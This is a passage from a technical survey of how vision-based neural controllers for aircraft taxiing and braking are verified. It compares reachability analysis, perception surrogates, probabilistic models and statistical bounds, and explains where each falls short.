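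The continuous result is not a complete proof, because the error bounds in step 2 come from samples. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues tried to confirm the bounds with two network verifiers, but the tools ran out of time or crashed on about 80 per cent of cells. Most of the remaining bounds held, but in a few cells the true error was about 5 per cent larger than the bound, so the researchers repeated the analysis with wider bounds.

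The method computes the sets of positions the aircraft can occupy during each step, but the published algorithm uses them only to check that the linear formula still applies. It counts a cell as a successor only if a step can end there. It could therefore miss a brief excursion over the edge, although checking those sets against the edge would catch it.

Real controllers don't act at perfectly regular intervals either. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues leave varying intervals to future work.

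### Reachability with simulator images

Chakraborty and Bansal avoid the perception surrogate by taking the images directly from X-Plane. Their method, Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, gives each state x a value V, which is the smallest margin to the runway's edge that the aircraft will have from then on. The current margin is l(x) = 10 − |p|, where p is the offset in metres. Working backwards from the end of the time horizon in short steps of length Δ, the calculation is approximately

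V(x, t) = min( l(x), V(x + f(x, u)·Δ, t + Δ) ).

Here u is the network's command and f gives the resulting rates of change of the state. As the time step shrinks toward zero, the formula becomes a differential equation, which Chakraborty and Bansal solve numerically on a grid. The states with V ≤ 0 form the backward reachable tube, the set of states from which the aircraft leaves the runway before the time horizon ends.

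The solver needs the network's command only at the grid points, so it can reuse one image per point at every time step.

Chakraborty and Bansal also computed the tube for a controller with perfect estimates. This tube lies inside the one for the real network, and the network causes the failures that start from states between the two boundaries. Many of these states are near the runway's edges, where the camera captures little of the runway when the aircraft points outwards. The unsafe region is larger on the right because the camera is on the right wing and has a narrower view of the runway from there.

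One part of the tube was unusually large, which led the researchers to a side marking that the network mistakes for the centreline. To test this explanation, they covered the marking with a patch in the runway's colour, and the aircraft stayed on the runway. It also stayed on the runway from the same start at nine in the evening, when the marking was barely visible. Further along the runway, darkness had the opposite effect: the centreline was hard to see, and the network steered the aircraft off the runway from a state that was safe in the morning. A result for one time of day therefore may not hold for another, even in the same simulator.

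Neighbouring grid points are 22 centimetres apart across the runway, 1.5 metres apart along it and 0.56 degrees apart in heading. If the network reacts differently to an image between them, the solver misses it. The computed tube can therefore omit unsafe states and include safe ones, so it neither proves safety nor confirms a failure. The method narrows the image gap but leaves the other two, because the modelled aircraft still follows simple equations and its command still changes continuously.

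### How closely surrogates match the camera

Akinwande and colleagues compared surrogate images with simulator frames at the same states, using frames they had kept out of their own models' training. They measured root mean square error per pixel, with brightness scaled from 0 to 1, and structural similarity, which compares small patches of the images and equals 1 for identical images. The table leaves out two smaller versions of the taxiing world model.

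| System | Surrogate | Parameters | Pixel error | Structural similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing | Original convolutional generator, retrained | 2.76 million | 0.041 | 0.855 |
| Taxiing | Smaller generator used in the proof | 232,000 | 0.041 | 0.849 |
| Taxiing | World model | 231,000 | 0.032 | 0.904 |
| Braking, grayscale | Generator | 430,000 | 0.186 | 0.449 |
| Braking, grayscale | World model | 30,000 | 0.167 | 0.713 |
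| Braking, colour | Generator | 3.86 million | 0.191 | 0.489 |
| Braking, colour | World model | 29,000 | 0.118 | 0.823 |

The world models are closer in every case, but the comparison is not entirely even. The colour world model received the sun's actual height for each frame, while the generators used the middle of their latent range. The braking generators may also have learned from scenes unlike the test frames, since their training data is unpublished. In taxiing, the smaller generator had the advantage of having learned indirectly from the test frames, but it still did worse.

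Even a close match between the surrogate's images and the camera's is not enough for the proof to apply to the camera. The pixel error is an average over many frames, while a failure may depend on a few unusual ones. It also weights all pixels equally, although some affect the steering much more than others. In the stress test, the smallest pixel changes that made TaxiNet fail were smaller than the average error of even the best taxiing surrogate.

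Geng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Deterministic World Models for Verification of Closed-loop Vision-based Systems*, train a surrogate that has no latent variables and produces exactly one image per state. Training penalises pixel differences between the real and generated images, with more weight on dark areas, where the important objects usually are. It also penalises differences between the controller's commands for the two images. On a cart-pole task, adding this second penalty reduced a 95 per cent bound on the deviation between surrogate and real runs from 0.111 to 0.093.

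Later results from the same project, now titled *Action-Guided Reachability*, show that image error and behaviour are only loosely related. Across four systems, the new surrogate had 3.2 to 16.6 times less squared image error than a generator with latent variables, while its runs strayed 1.2 to 50 times less. On at least one system, cutting the image error at least threefold made the runs only 1.2 times more faithful.

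Removing the latent variables makes verification easier, but it also removes the variation they represent. A surrogate that generates one image per state cannot show the same position in both sunshine and rain. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that cluttered backgrounds and large changes in lighting may cause difficulties.

### Probabilities in place of proofs

Another approach models the network's mistakes instead of its images. In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) studied a 24-layer version of TaxiNet that takes full-size colour images. They ran it on 11,108 labelled images, sorted the offsets into five classes and the headings into three, and counted how often the network took one class for another, which gives a table called a confusion matrix. The aircraft pointed right in 1,972 images. The network classed 1,017 of these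 as right, 744 as straight and 211 as left, so the probabilities are 0.516, 0.377 and 0.107.

Combining these probabilities with a table of steering commands and a table of aircraft movements gives a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current state and chance. The model checker PRISM then computes the probability that the aircraft drifts more than 8 metres from the centreline, or turns more than 35 degrees away from it, within a given number of steps.

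The published tables are enough to work out the shortest failures by hand. An aircraft that starts straight on the centreline has about a 1 per cent chance of turning too far within two steps and about a 0.9 per cent chance of leaving the taxiway within three. These probabilities are partly a result of how coarse the model is. For example, an aircraft classed as right of centre and pointing right moves to the far-right class in one step if the controller steers straight, wherever it was within its class.

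The result also assumes that the test images represent what the aircraft will encounter and that each new image is an independent draw. But a shadow or a marking can mislead the network several times in a row. When the aircraft is pointing right, the probability that the network reads "straight" three times in a row is about 5 per cent if the errors are independent, but could be as high as 38 per cent if one persistent cause explains all three.

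The model leaves out mistakes that never occurred in the data. The network never output "right" for any of the 2,101 images of an aircraft pointing left, so the model gives this mistake a probability of zero. By the 3/n rule, its rate could still be as high as 0.14 per cent. Păsăreanu and colleagues also computed confidence intervals to allow for limited data, but these don't cover the unseen mistakes. The interval calculation could not go beyond a horizon setting of four within two hours, while PRISM took less than 0.1 seconds with a setting of 30.

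They also added a run-time check that rejects an image if the network's internal activity matches a pattern associated with large errors. The aircraft then takes another image, and it aborts after too many rejections in a row. About 82 per cent of the test images passed, and the network classified the heading correctly in 76 per cent of those, compared with 70 per cent of all images. The check lowered the computed probability of failure. With a limit of ten rejections, the chance of aborting at any one step is about 3 in 100 million in the model, but a dirty lens could cause ten rejections in a row.

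Sivaramakrishnan, Pilipovsky and colleagues (2024), in *SAVER*, sampled complete runs in a TaxiNet simulator instead. Each run started 5 metres from the centreline with a heading error of 10 degrees, and random noise altered every pixel. The requirement was that, after 100 metres, the aircraft should be within 1 metre of the centreline with at least 90 per cent probability. To choose the number of runs n, they used

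n ≥ ln(2/β) / (2ε²),

where ε is the permitted error in any estimated probability and β is the chance of exceeding it. With ε = 0.1 and β = 0.001, this gives 381 runs, which took two hours.

The controller did not meet the requirement, so the tool calculated how much wider the limit would have to be. One method added 0.9 metres and the other 1.25 metres. The 0.9-metre figure is the distance within which 90 per cent of the sampled runs ended, but that estimate can be off by 10 percentage points, so the guarantee covers only 80 per cent of runs. The 1.25-metre figure comes from the worst of a required 126 samples and supports the 90 per cent claim with 99.9 per cent confidence.

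Neither figure applies to other starting states, other kinds of noise or the aircraft's position earlier in the run. The noise had a variance of 50, or a standard deviation of about seven on a scale of 256 grey levels. This is about the size of the smallest disturbance that drove the aircraft off the runway in the stress test. The effects of random noise mostly cancel out across the pixels, so a guarantee about it doesn't rule out failure from a disturbance whose pixel changes push the steering in the same direction. Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues' approach has the advantage of running the simulator itself, so it doesn't need a perception surrogate.

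### Enlarging the model to cover its errors

A model conforms to a richer system if it allows everything that system can do. An engineer can make a simple model conform by adding disturbances to it. For the dynamics, the engineer runs the model and the simulator from the same states with the same commands, measures the largest difference after one step, and uses it as the range of ε. A proof with that range covers the simulator's dynamics as long as the difference never exceeds that range. But sampling can miss the largest difference, as it did with some of the linear steering formulas in the continuous-time study. A larger range also makes the reachable sets grow, which can cause new false alarms.

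*Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives a corresponding condition for images. For every state and environment, some latent value must produce an image within ε of the real one. If the verifier considers all images within ε of each generated image, the set it computes contains every state the system could reach with the real camera. A proof of safety would then carry over to the real system, provided the dynamics are also right.

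Ma and colleagues tested their controllers in X-Plane, in CARLA and on a one-tenth-scale car, but they do not report a measured ε. No finite test could establish the condition, because it covers every possible environment. For the small car, they adapted a generator from CARLA using 400 hand-labelled images. If 400 new images all met the condition, then by the 3/n rule up to 0.75 per cent of images could still violate it. At that rate, if violations occurred independently, 78 per cent of runs with 200 images would include at least one.

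A large ε would also make a proof much harder. For TaxiNet, an allowance of 0.032 per pixel would permit disturbances as large as those that caused failures in the stress test. The verifier probably could not certify the controller then, so this remedy needs a surrogate that matches the camera much more closely in every pixel.

Their other bound concerns the starting states. They draw 2,000 at random and attempt a proof for each, covering all latent values. If a share q of the proofs succeeds, then with confidence 1 − δ the probability that a random start is safe is at least

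q − √( ln(2/δ) / (2 · 2,000) ).

At 95 per cent confidence, the second term is about 3 percentage points, so even 2,000 successful proofs would guarantee only about 97 per cent. The bound also depends on the condition about the images, which is untested.

Geng and colleagues instead measure how far whole runs diverge. They start the real and the surrogate system from the same random states and record the largest distance between the two runs in each pair. They sort the distances from k pairs from smallest to largest and take the one at rank ⌈0.95·(k + 1)⌉. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, gives at least a 95 per cent probability that a new pair from the same starting distribution stays within this distance. They enlarge the final reachable set by this distance, then check whether it lies inside the goal.

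The enlargement reduces the share of successful cells that the verifier can confirm, especially when the goal leaves little margin. The cart-pole must end with its pole within 12 degrees (0.209 radians) of upright. The enlargement of 0.093 takes up 44 per cent of that margin, and the confirmed share fell from 85 to 13 per cent. On a pendulum, the enlargement takes up a third of the margin, and the share fell from 93 to 65 per cent. On MountainCar, it fell only from 96 to 94 per cent. (The paper defines these shares inconsistently, but a larger set can only reduce the number of confirmed cells.) For the older type of generator, the cart-pole enlargement would be 1.47, about seven times the permitted angle, so the verifier could not confirm any cells.

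The 95 per cent figure applies to the whole starting set, not to each cell. The cart-pole grid has 3,600 cells, and if the distance bound failed for every start in 180 of them and held everywhere else, the overall figure would still be 95 per cent. The later version of the work says its certificates hold only for the surrogate system and leaves their transfer to the real one for future work.

### Replaying counterexamples

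Replaying a failing run in the richer simulator can show whether the failure also occurs there, but failures that depend on the images are harder to reproduce. A generator's latent variables have no counterpart in X-Plane, so an engineer can reproduce the starting state but not the exact images. A physical latent variable such as the sun's height avoids this problem because CARLA can set it directly. But the verified colour braking system lets the sun's height change 20 times a second, whereas each training run kept it fixed. A failure that requires the sun to jump between the horizon and overhead might recur in an exact CARLA replay and still be impossible on a real road.

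Chakraborty and Bansal simulated runs from selected states in their computed tubes and confirmed several failures, including the one with the side marking, but they do not report what share of the tube they confirmed. Akinwande and colleagues rechecked failing runs at higher precision, but with the same surrogate and dynamics. They do cite robotics research in which failures found in a learned world model carried over to the real system. Nobody appears to have published what share of the counterexamples found with a simplified model of these controllers are still failures when replayed in a full simulator.

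Simulation can test certificates in the same way, by starting runs from certified cells. Geng and colleagues ran 100 simulations from each cell of their three tasks, using the original rendered images. Before they enlarged the sets, all 100 runs from every certified cell reached the goal. This result is encouraging, but the test was fairly easy because these simulators draw simple pictures without changes in lighting, and there is no gap in dynamics.

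The braking system would suit a replay study because its falsified cells are already known. Most of those cells would be unsafe with any controller, so they remain unsafe whatever the camera shows, as long as the dynamics stay the same. A high overall survival rate would therefore be weak evidence about the surrogate's images. Only the 150 or so cells that some controller could keep safe would test whether the generated images lead to the same failures as CARLA's.
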